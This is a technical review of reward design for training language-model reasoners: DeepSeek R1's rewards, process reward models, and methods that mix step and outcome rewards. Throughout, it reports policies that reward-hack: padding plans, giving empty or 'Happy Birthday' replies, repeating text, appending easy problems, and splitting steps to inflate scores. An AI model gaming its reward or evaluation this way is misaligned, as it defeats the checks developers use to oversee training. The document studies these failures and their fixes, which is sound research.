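DeepSeek did use learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, because these have no answer key. The second reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included general requests and preference rewards from these models. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning problems throughout.

The preferences for helpfulness came from DeepSeek-V3 rather than directly from people. The model compared each pair of responses four times, in random order, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of winners and losers so that the reward model wouldn't simply favour long answers. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe, scored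 both the reasoning and the summary.

R1's ArenaHard score rose by 17 points in this final stage. Some of that gain probably came from R1 being judged in much the same way in training and on the benchmark. DeepSeek had collected its preference pairs using a language model with ArenaHard's own judging prompt, and R1 was trained towards that model's judgments before a different language model graded it on ArenaHard.

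DeepSeek says it stopped at 400 steps because longer training on preference rewards led to reward hacking. The supplement's evidence is a short passage and one graph from a run with the helpfulness reward model, in which the reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces falls. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't quite establish hacking, because a model that became more helpful in conversation while getting worse at programming could produce the same two curves. To show hacking, DeepSeek would have needed people to compare early and late responses and find that the late ones were no better. The run also didn't use a PRM, so the graph can't support the claim that process rewards in particular get hacked.

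### What the answer check depends on

DeepSeek says R1-Zero's success depended heavily on a reliable reward. It found two reliable ways to check answers: fixed rules, and a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one. This comparison works well for answers of a phrase or a sentence, but much less well for long or open-ended writing. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

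A good check can also take work to build. For its cold-start programming data, DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 contest problems whose official tests were not public. It had a language model write programs that generated tests. It then discarded any test that known correct solutions failed and, from the rest, selected tests that known incorrect solutions failed.

A reliable check can also be too slow. Tests for software-engineering tasks took so long to run that DeepSeek made little use of them in reinforcement learning. R1 resolved 49.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 42.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3. That gain was modest next to those in mathematics.

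*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards, which would relax the first of these requirements. This is plausible for random errors. If a checker is wrong 10 percent of the time regardless of the answer, correct answers still earn 0.9 on average and incorrect ones 0.1, so training still favours correct answers, but with a weaker signal. Errors that always favour the same bad habit are more dangerous, because the policy can learn the habit.

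The other requirement is a capable base model. An answer check can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes finds, which is the coverage condition of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie in practice. DeepSeek concluded from its failures with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters that researchers should use large models. But its supplement also reports that Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 percent for the version that Qwen had tuned to follow instructions. A model's earlier training therefore seems to matter as well as its size.

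DeepSeek-V3-Base may also have benefited from the web data used in its pretraining, which DeepSeek says contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The phrase "without human demonstrations" therefore describes only the training after pretraining.

For smaller models, imitating R1 worked better than repeating its training. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0 percent on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent when it was instead trained to imitate R1's 800,000 samples.

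### Rewards in the open models of 2026

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses outcome checks, in the form of rules and test cases, to reward tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has replaced reward models that output only a number with the policy itself, which writes out an evaluation against a rubric. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to evaluate along with its other skills. DeepSeek says this takes only a small set of human annotations.

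*GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese open model, describes right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics, science, code and tool use. These come from "judge models or evaluation systems", depending on the task. For general requests, it combines rules, outcome reward models and judges that write out evaluations. It rates the outcome reward models as steadier than the written evaluations but easier to hack. Neither report lists a PRM among its rewards for reasoning.

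Written rubrics don't fully answer DeepSeek's third objection, though. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model before training. A stronger judge didn't fix this. The gains were concentrated in criteria, such as completeness, that a response can meet by including something, and the rubrics omitted other kinds of failure.

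Fine-grained feedback has meanwhile come back by another route. Both developers finish with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own attempts and learns from how teacher models would have continued them. In GLM-5 the teachers are checkpoints from earlier training stages, and each token's advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

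where x is the question and y the attempt. A token gets positive credit if the teacher finds it more likely than the student does. DeepSeek-V4 learns from more than ten specialist teachers and compares the probabilities of every possible next token, because scoring only the chosen token made training less stable. The specialists in mathematics and coding had learned largely from outcome rewards, so the final model gets feedback on every token without anyone having labelled a step.

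## Reinforcement learning against a model of human step labels

DeepSeek warned that policies would inevitably hack a learned PRM, but published no run showing this. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) published several such runs in *Stop Summation*. They trained a PRM on PRM800K, OpenAI's 800,000 human step labels, and used it to reward three base models, with and without answer checks. When they added up the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed almost at once. Their method, PURE, combines the scores differently and delays the collapse.

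The PRM was good for its time, scoring 57.5 on ProcessBench, just above the previous best of 56.5. Using it to choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem gave 62.6 percent accuracy, compared with 57.4 percent for majority voting.

### Adding up scores or taking the worst

Reinforcement learning normally values a step by its return, the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. This PRM gives positive scores to steps it accepts and negative scores to steps it rejects, so every extra accepted step raises the return, even if it does nothing to solve the problem.

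PURE counts only the worst step. If r_t is the PRM's score for step t, n is the number of steps and w is the step with the lowest score, the return for step t is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Developers use the lowest step score to choose among finished solutions, and PURE applies the same rule in training. Steps before the lowest-scoring step share its score because they led to it, while later steps get nothing because they don't affect the minimum.

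To avoid rewriting the code that adds up rewards, Cheng and colleagues rescale the scores first:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(-r_j/T)}\;r_i$$

The fraction is a softmax, a set of weights that add up to 1, and it gives the lowest scores the largest weights. As the temperature T approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step gets all the weight and the sum becomes the minimum score.

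Suppose a policy answers the pen problem in four steps and gets £9 instead of £8. The scores below are invented, and the returns leave out the baseline that training subtracts. The last column uses a temperature of 0.1, as PURE does.

| Step | PRM score | Return, sum | Return, minimum | Return, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: find the cost, then subtract it from £20 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.58 |
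| 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.58 |
| 20 − 12 = 9 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.58 |
| Maya gets £9 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.05 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, only the planning sentence has a positive return, so training favours planning over calculating. Adding a second planning sentence with a score of 0.9 would raise the solution's total from 0.7 to 1.6. Under the minimum rule, the solution would still score −0.6, however many good steps the policy added.

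The minimum rule loses some of the precision that makes step scores attractive, since the correct multiplication gets the same return as the wrong subtraction. It also creates a new incentive to stop early, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. A policy that stopped after the plan would score 0.9.

### Results on three base models

The policies trained on about 8,000 MATH problems of medium to high difficulty, with eight attempts at each. For each base model, one run used only PRM scores, another used only answer checks, and a third used PRM scores on every problem plus answer checks on a random tenth. The runs with PRM scores used PURE's minimum rule. The table shows the accuracy of each run's best checkpoint, in percent.

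| Base model | Reward | Average | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.6 | 71.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 10.0 | 52.5 |
| | PRM | 45.6 | 76.2 | 37.1 | 41.2 | 13.3 | 60.0 |
| | Answer checks | 43.8 | 75.6 | 32.7 | 39.0 | 16.7 | 55.0 |
| | Both | 47.6 | 80.4 | 37.9 | 43.0 | 16.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 39.5 | 71.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 | 13.3 | 47.5 |
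| | PRM | 49.3 | 81.8 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 60.0 |
| | Answer checks | 48.3 | 79.4 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 60.0 |
| | Both | 53.3 | 82.6 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 20.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 33.5 | 61.4 | 23.5 | 29.3 | 13.3 | 40.0 |
| | PRM | 40.3 | 75.2 | 26.5 | 36.4 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| | Answer checks | 40.6 | 74.2 | 27.9 | 36.0 | 10.0 | 55.0 |
| | Both | 43.3 | 76.0 | 31.6 | 37.2 | 16.7 | 55.0 |

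Training with PRM scores alone worked about as well as training with answer checks. The runs that used the PRM reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in around 30 percent of the training steps. This figure counts only policy updates and leaves out the compute needed to score every attempt with a 7-billion-parameter PRM and the work people had done to label its training data.

The PRM-only runs still depended indirectly on answer keys, because PRM800K's labellers had seen them. The PRM had probably also been trained on solutions to many of the MATH questions whose solutions it was now scoring.

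When the sum replaced the minimum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, even when a tenth of the problems had answer checks. By step 80 the benchmark average was around 30, below the model's 39.5 before this training.

The best result, 53.3 percent, depends heavily on AMC 2023, a 40-question test on which the model trained with the combined reward got nine more questions right than the model trained with either reward alone. Without AMC, the combined reward averages 46.0 percent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and each single reward averages about 45.3. On the other two base models, the combined reward beat answer checks by 3.8 and 2.7 points, and those gains didn't depend on AMC. Adding some answer checks therefore probably helps, though by less than the best result suggests.

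Reporting the best checkpoint also makes the PRM-only runs look better than they were. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the policy began hacking the PRM at step 270 of a planned 500. The PRM's reward rose while accuracy fell sharply, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the problem. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every PRM-only experiment and concluded that the minimum rule delays hacking but doesn't prevent it.

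### What the policies learned to write

When the step scores were summed, policies learned to write plans without solving the problem. One policy was asked to add three trigonometric fractions and wrote seven steps with headings, such as converting cotangents to tangents and combining the results, but never calculated anything. Each step was reasonable advice, and the PRM's scores did not depend on whether the policy had followed it.

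A second kind of hack came from the baseline, the group's average step score. PURE's code starts a new step at each blank line, and one version of the training subtracted the baseline from every step, so a solution with more steps lost more. The policy stopped leaving blank lines and wrote each solution as a single long step. In one example, which asked for the median of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32, it put a corner in the wrong place and got √545, about 23.3, instead of 30, all within one step. Calculating the baseline per token fixed this.

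The third kind ended every PRM-only run that went on long enough. The policy replied "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the PRM scored these replies highly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM's design, since its input stops at the step being scored and doesn't show whether the solution ends there. The minimum rule must make this worse, because a reply with no mathematics has no bad step to lower the score.

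Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, got the same result with a different PRM. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, using the lowest step score from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The problems were far too hard for such a small model, so it had few correct solutions to learn from and could easily avoid mistakes by writing an empty opening.

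Answer checks also failed when Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined reward with the step scores doubled. At training step 361, the answer check began to pass some long, highly repetitive solutions. This rewarded the repetition too, and by step 365 training had collapsed.

Giving these solutions a reward of 0 barely helped, because the program that detected them looked for repeated strings and the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. The PRM didn't detect them either, because its training data contained nothing like them.

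### More steps, fewer steps and someone else's problem

Policies have also gamed step scores that came from no human labels at all. For *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter model judged every step of a solution 16 times, and the majority vote became the step's label. The researchers then trained a smaller PRM to write out a check of each step and finish with a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards combined the two:

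$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y$$

Here k is the number of steps the PRM accepts out of n, and y is 1 if the verdict is favourable and 0 if not. Solutions in the wrong format receive no reward.

This was the worst of the four reward designs tested, because the policy learned to split its work into ever smaller steps. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 at training step 270, when it used separate steps for explaining the notation and for simple arithmetic. Both solutions reached the correct answer, 70.

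Splitting raises the reward only slightly, from 0.979 to 0.990 if the PRM rejects one step in each version. GRPO can turn this into a large difference in advantage because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the attempts in a group were short and half long, and nothing else differed, the long ones would get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. This gap is as large as the one between right and wrong answers in the first pen example.

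Another design divided each step's reward by the number of steps and had the opposite effect. Unless penalised for doing so, the policy put its entire solution into one step.

Before the researchers added strict format rules, policies also learned to append to their answers a problem they could already solve. One policy answered a question about a woman's morning walk incorrectly, then multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the reward model gave the response the maximum reward. This also worked against an ORM, but only after about 400 training steps, while the PRMs' rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100.

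With the format rules in place, using the PRM's verdict alone as the reward gave an average accuracy of 47.4 percent on six benchmarks, against 43.9 percent for answer checks. Giving credit only to steps whose label agreed with the verdict raised accuracy on three of those benchmarks from 41.1 to 44.0 percent, but solutions grew ever longer unless the reward included a penalty on the number of steps.

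### Scores that can only fall

Conditional Reward Modeling, from Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, keeps the sum but changes what it adds up. Its scorer predicts h_t, the probability that a solution goes wrong at step t if it has been right until then. The reward for the step is

$$r_t=\log(1-h_t),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t=\log\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

so the total is the logarithm of the probability that the whole solution is right. No step can score above zero, which means that padding cannot raise the total. If the four steps of the £9 solution had h values of 0.02, 0.03, 0.9 and 0.1, they would add up to −2.46, a probability of 8.6 percent. Another planning step with an h of 0.02 would lower the total by 0.02.

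The researchers trained this scorer and two others on *Math-Shepherd*'s computed labels. One of the others was an ordinary PRM, and the other learned to rank steps against each other. To measure padding, they computed

$$\text{repeat score}=\max_{n\in\{2,3\}}\left(1-\frac{\text{distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams}}\right)$$

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "Find the values find the values" contains five two-word runs, of which three are distinct, and four three-word runs, of which three are also distinct. Its repeat score is 0.4, because the repeated share is 0.4 for two-word runs and 0.25 for three-word runs, and the score is the larger of the two.

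With the ordinary PRM and the ranking model, rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell, and repeat scores came close to 1. One policy started answering a question about how many residents of a town own four kinds of item, then repeatedly wrote that it should find the maximum and minimum of a function. Training with the conditional scorer stayed stable.

Averaged over six benchmarks, the conditional scorer reached 48.5 percent without answer checks, compared with 42.2 for PURE and 36.9 for the ordinary PRM. Answer checks alone reached 43.7. Adding them raised the conditional scorer to 49.7 and PURE to 46.7. Some of the differences are fragile because they rest on few questions. The conditional scorer's 16.7-point lead over PURE on AIME 2024, for example, is a difference of five questions.

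Keeping scores at or below zero doesn't by itself explain the stability. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues took logarithms of the ordinary PRM's scores, every reward was again zero or less, but the policy's responses shrank and its accuracy was poor. A shorter solution collects fewer penalties, which would explain the shrinking. The conditional scorer creates the same incentive to shorten solutions. Perhaps training with it stays stable because the scorer is also trained on the final outcome, so it learns that any solution with a wrong answer must have gone wrong somewhere.

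### Were the human labels to blame?

The early collapse in PURE's experiments came from how the scores were combined, not from the labels. When Cheng and colleagues changed only the method of combining scores, keeping the same labels and the same PRM, the first sign of trouble appeared at training step 270 instead of step 25. An earlier paper, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), had also found policies writing nonsense and unnecessary steps. Its remedies also changed the rewards rather than the labels, so that the policy could not keep raising its total reward by writing more.

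The empty answers suggest a fault in the learned scorer rather than in the human labels. No labeller would accept "Happy Birthday" as a solution, but PRM800K contains few if any such answers for a scorer to learn from. Tiwari and colleagues also got an empty answer using Qwen's PRM, which was trained on sampled continuations and a language-model judge, so this failure can occur without human labels.

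A policy trained against a process reward model from Skywork, another developer, received high rewards for elaborate but wrong solutions. Its reward passed 0.8 while its accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. On new problems, rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics cut their average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so about 43 percent of the gain in score came from style.

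Cheng and colleagues may also have lost useful information from the labels by training their PRM to sort steps into only two classes, with none for neutral steps. OpenAI's neutral label would have suited much of the planning that PURE's policies produced.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the labels in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels. The other learned without them, placing the first error where the original language model's probabilities made an error most plausible. They then used both PRMs in PURE's training set-up, with the minimum rule.

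The process reward model (PRM) with human labels did worse than the one without them. Training against the PRM with human labels collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training against the PRM without labels did not collapse on either model, and on the smaller one it beat training against answer checks by about four points on average. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the policy eventually hacked both PRMs.

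This is surprising, but it doesn't show that the human labels were wrong. Cheng and colleagues had used the same labels, minimum rule and Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy with a different scorer, and their run lasted 270 steps. The two PRMs were also trained differently. The one without labels had an extra term that discouraged overconfidence, and a less confident scorer may be harder to exploit. Gadetsky and colleagues investigated the difference but could not fully explain it.

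Human labels still seem to be better for finding errors. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) acknowledges that its PRM, trained only on outcomes, lags behind PRMs trained on human step labels, and describes reward hacking as an open problem for reinforcement learning with any PRM. Cheng and colleagues suggest retraining the PRM as the policy changes. With human labels, that would mean paying people to mark empty and repetitive answers as they appear, a step the PURE experiments did not include.

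## Formulas for mixing step rewards with outcome rewards

Training on step scores alone led policies to write empty answers, and a policy rewarded only by answer checks learns nothing from problems it never solves. Several groups have therefore combined the two rewards. PURE did this by adding answer checks on a tenth of its problems. Later designs combine them in the reward formula itself and differ mainly in how much a high step score can offset a wrong answer.

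### A fixed weighted sum

The simplest hybrid reward is a weighted average:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{process}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The process weight λ is the share of the reward that comes from the steps. For the pen problem, suppose the process part is the fraction of steps that are correct, counting a step only if every earlier step is correct.

| Rollout | Right steps | Right answer | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
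|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no errors | 2 of 2 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: bad subtraction | 1 of 2 | No | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| C: wrong from the start | 0 of 2 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: two errors cancel | 0 of 2 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The weight does not affect rollouts A and C, but it determines which of B and D scores higher. Above two-thirds, the wrong answer with one good step scores higher than the right answer with no good steps.

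*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) tested five weights on GSM8K, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B. A program compared each step's result with the calculations in the dataset's reference solution, and solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference lost some reward. People wrote the reference solutions, but nobody rated the model's steps. The last two columns cover a sample of 45 questions.

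| Process weight | Accuracy (%) | Valid reasoning (%) | Difference from reference length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8 | 40 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 49.3 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 57.4 | – | – |
| 0.9 | 61.1 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 1 (process only) | 63.7 | 22 | 6.5 |

Accuracy rose with the process weight, except that it was lower at a weight of 0.1 than with no process reward. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the process and outcome rewards conflicted. The 4.5-point gap is larger than the choice of test questions would usually produce, but there is only one accuracy figure per weight, so chance variation in that training run could still explain it.

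The gain from process rewards probably came from partial credit, which separates failed attempts that would otherwise all have scored 0. It can't have come from better credit assignment within a solution, because the formula gives one number per solution and GRPO treats all of the solution's tokens alike. The process reward also includes most of the outcome reward, since the last calculation in a GSM8K reference solution usually produces the answer.

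Palandye and colleagues found that 22 percent of solutions were valid after process-only training, compared with 40 percent after outcome-only training, although their abstract states that process-only training produced more valid reasoning. The process-only model sometimes repeated steps, and a repeated correct step presumably still counted as correct. Giving the outcome reward a small share (λ = 0.9) lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but produced the most valid reasoning.

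Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, used logic puzzles to test different weights. Their model had only 107 million parameters. A generator wrote all the puzzles about one invented world, in which people lend, sell and break objects. In the deductive puzzles, the model follows events forward to work out, for example, who ends up with an ivory chess piece. In the abductive ones, the generator hides one event or starting fact and the model must infer it.

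The reward was not quite a plain sum:

$$R=\begin{cases}\lambda P+(1-\lambda) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

P is 1 if the model's whole written solution matches the generator's reference solution, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with a faulty solution therefore receives a reward of 1 − λ, and a wrong answer receives 0 regardless of its steps.

With pure outcome reward, the model did worse on abductive puzzles than it had before reinforcement learning. A process weight of 0.2 reversed this decline, and performance on deductive puzzles improved most at 0.8. Zhu and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in a graph. They counted a test solution as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning matched the reference. Pure outcome training never rewarded the reasoning, so the model may have matched the reference reasoning less often on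 abductive puzzles without getting fewer answers right.

Both studies used very small models and narrow tasks, so their best weights may not work best for larger models or other tasks. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once and warn against reading much into gaps of a few points.

### Letting the answer check decide when steps count

The reward in the logic puzzles has a gate, which blocks credit for steps unless the answer is right. This stops a policy from earning reward with good-looking steps that lead nowhere, but it gives no help on problems that the policy never solves. The gate in *VeriGate* works the other way round and uses step scores only when every attempt in a group has failed:

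$$A_{i,j}=\begin{cases}A_i^{\text{GRPO}} & \text{if some attempts succeed and some fail}\\[4pt] \dfrac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)} & \text{if all attempts fail}\end{cases}\qquad c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j} r_{i,k}$$

Here r is the PRM's score for a step, and c is the sum of the scores from step j to the end of attempt i. The method then subtracts the group's average c and divides by the standard deviation. If all attempts succeed, the advantage is zero as usual.

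Suppose a group has only two attempts, rollouts B and C, and both are wrong. The PRM scores B's steps 0.9 and 0.2, and C's steps 0.3 and 0.2. The values of c are 1.1 and 0.2 for B, and 0.5 and 0.2 for C, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.37. B's correct multiplication gets an advantage of +1.63 and its bad subtraction gets −0.82, whereas plain GRPO would have given every step zero.

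Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard problems. A policy that solves a problem 5 percent of the time fails eight attempts in a row with probability 0.95⁸, or 66 percent. Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6 percent of the MATH problems before training and on 39.9 percent after one pass of GRPO.

The step scores came from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which was trained using sampled continuations and a language-model judge. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, computed from the published scores.

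| Reward | Gate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checks, GRPO | – | 24.8 |
| Answer checks, Dr. GRPO (a bias-corrected variant) | – | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores | No | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores | Yes | 26.7 |
| Step-by-step credit | No | 21.7 |
| Step-by-step credit (*VeriGate*) | Yes | 27.8 |

Adding the gate to a single score for the whole solution raised accuracy by 16.7 points, and replacing that score with credit for each step added only 1.1 more. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, came within 1.2 points of the full method.

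*VeriGate* reports in its abstract average relative gains over GRPO of about 20 percent for this policy and 12 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. On the larger model, AIME accuracy rose from 6.7 to 10 percent, or one more correct answer out of 30. Without AIME, that model's average relative gain falls from 12 percent to about 4.

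PURE's first runs also added up step scores, and this made them collapse. *VeriGate* defends against this with a proof that shifting or rescaling every c on a problem by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged, so a writing style that raises them all equally gains nothing. But padding raises c more for early steps than for late ones, so the proof doesn't cover it. The main protection is probably that the PRM has no influence once any attempt succeeds.

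The gated policy did seem to hack less. In one comparison, a policy trained on the product of step scores got 0.51 from Qwen's PRM but 0.03 from a second PRM that it had not trained against. The gated policy got 0.20 from Qwen's PRM and 0.14 from the second. Both policies got about 1.6 percent of answers right, so the gated policy's higher score from the second PRM did not come with more solved problems.

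The researchers also tried adding the answer check to every step's score on every problem, with weights from 0 to 1. No weight helped consistently, and some lowered accuracy on GSM8K and AMC. Verma (2026) also advises gating a multi-part reward on correctness once the policy starts to hack it. This advice comes from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of training search agents and other models on a few processors.

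### Normalising scores before adding them

Simply adding rewards together can go wrong because they have different scales. An answer check gives 0 or 1, while a learned reward model's score may range over tens of points. Even if the score has a weight of 0.1 and the answer check has a weight of 0.9, a ten-point difference in score between two solutions counts for more than the answer check.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, squeeze the learned scores into narrow bands around the answer check's verdict. Their method, HERO, first sorts the attempts at a problem into right and wrong. Within each set, it rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If u is the rescaled score, the reward is

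$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the answer is wrong}\\ (1-\beta)+2\beta u & \text{if the answer is right}\end{cases}$$

When α and β are both 0.05, wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and right answers earn between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose the reward model gives 9 and 4 points to pen solutions A and D, which have the right answer, and 3 and −2 points to B and C, which don't. A's reward is then 1.05, D's is 0.95, B's is 0.05 and C's is −0.05. The reward model's scores can put D's reward below A's, but not below B's, because D's answer is right and B's is wrong.

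HERO's learned score rates a whole solution rather than individual steps, and comes from a model trained on solutions with checked answers. HERO is relevant here because its formula could also take a PRM's score for a solution, and because Tao and colleagues compared it directly with a plain weighted sum. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems. The first column gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers, and the second gives accuracy on 250 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check.

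| Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Answer check only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Plain sum, answer check weighted 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Plain sum, answer check weighted 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Plain sum, answer check weighted 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The plain sums did about as well as the answer check alone, a milder result than Tao and colleagues' claim that naive addition destabilises training. Part of HERO's advantage comes from giving more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Without this weighting, HERO scored 60.8 and 69.4, still well above the plain sums.

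Most of the benefit seems to come from grading the wrong answers. Using graded rewards only for wrong answers raised accuracy on the easily checked benchmarks from 59.4 to 61.4. This makes sense for groups in which every attempt fails. But in those groups, standard GRPO would divide by the group's standard deviation, stretching rewards within 0.05 of zero into full-sized advantages. The reward model alone would then determine what the policy learns, much as the PRM does in *VeriGate*.

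HERO also inherits the answer check's mistakes. Tao and colleagues trained other versions on problems where the check had failed to confirm the model's answer, often because a right answer can take many forms. The version trained with the answer check alone scored 47.4 on the easily checked benchmarks, below the model's score of 48.2 before reinforcement learning. The version trained with HERO scored 56.8, only 1.7 points more than the one trained with the reward model alone.

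In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. This was a harder problem because they had an answer key for the final answers but not for whether each search was sensible. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to rate each step against written principles such as relevance and consistency, using search attempts filtered for quality first by GPT-5 and then by people. On their own test of right and wrong steps, this judge was correct 61.3 percent of the time, barely better than the original model's 59.0 percent.

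Their method is called Principle Process Reward (PPR), and its normalisation step, ReNorm, is a single subtraction:

$$r_t=\hat r_t+o-1$$

The judge's score for step t lies between 0 and 1, and o is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The step's reward is therefore at least 0 when the answer is right and at most 0 when it is wrong. For example, a search that the judge scores 0.8 receives a reward of 0.8 in a successful attempt and −0.2 in a failed one. The last token also receives o.

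Xu and colleagues compared ReNorm with other mixes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The figures are average accuracy on three sets of questions.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (an earlier method, Search-R1) | 42.9 |
| Raw step scores alongside the outcome | 38.4 |
| Step scores rescaled to the size of the outcome reward | 43.6 |
| Sum of step scores added to the outcome | 44.6 |
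| ReNorm | 49.1 |
| Mix without the written principles | 35.5 |

They report that combining the rewards without ReNorm made training severely unstable and sometimes caused it to collapse. This is stronger evidence against simply adding the rewards than HERO's comparison, although two of the cruder mixes still finished slightly above outcome-only training. Removing the written principles from the judge's instructions hurt performance more than any change to the mixing formula.

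ReNorm leaves one incentive for unnecessary searches. If training adds up the rewards without discounting, an agent that will answer correctly gets more reward by searching more. Two searches scored 0.8 each and a correct answer total 2.6, and a third such search raises the total to 3.4. In practice, the policy did not exploit this and settled on a single search per question.

### Fading out the step scores

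A developer can also use step scores early in training and then withdraw them. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tried this with agents that edit film trailers. The agent chooses shots, puts them in order, trims them to length or, in a task called Fine Cut, adds sound and transitions. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 such tasks for 50 updates. Their formula adds two advantages instead of two rewards:

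$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

The outcome part is GRPO's usual advantage for the whole attempt. The process part compares the score for turn t with the scores that other attempts at the same task received at turn t. Each turn's score is the average of three ratings by a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

With λ fixed at 0.5, the process reward at first improved the agent's use of tools and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later the agent reasoned too long and made redundant tool calls. The process reward kept rising while outcome scores fell and the agent completed fewer tasks. In every task type except Fine Cut, the fixed-weight agent ended up doing worse than one trained on outcomes alone.

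In another run, Zhao and colleagues kept λ at 0.5 until update 20, gradually lowered it to zero by update 30, and used only outcome rewards for the last 20 updates. This agent scored 0.447 overall on tasks from films it had not seen, compared with 0.413 for outcome-only training and 0.284 before training. On Fine Cut it scored 0.293, compared with 0.239 for the fixed weight and 0.201 for outcome-only training.

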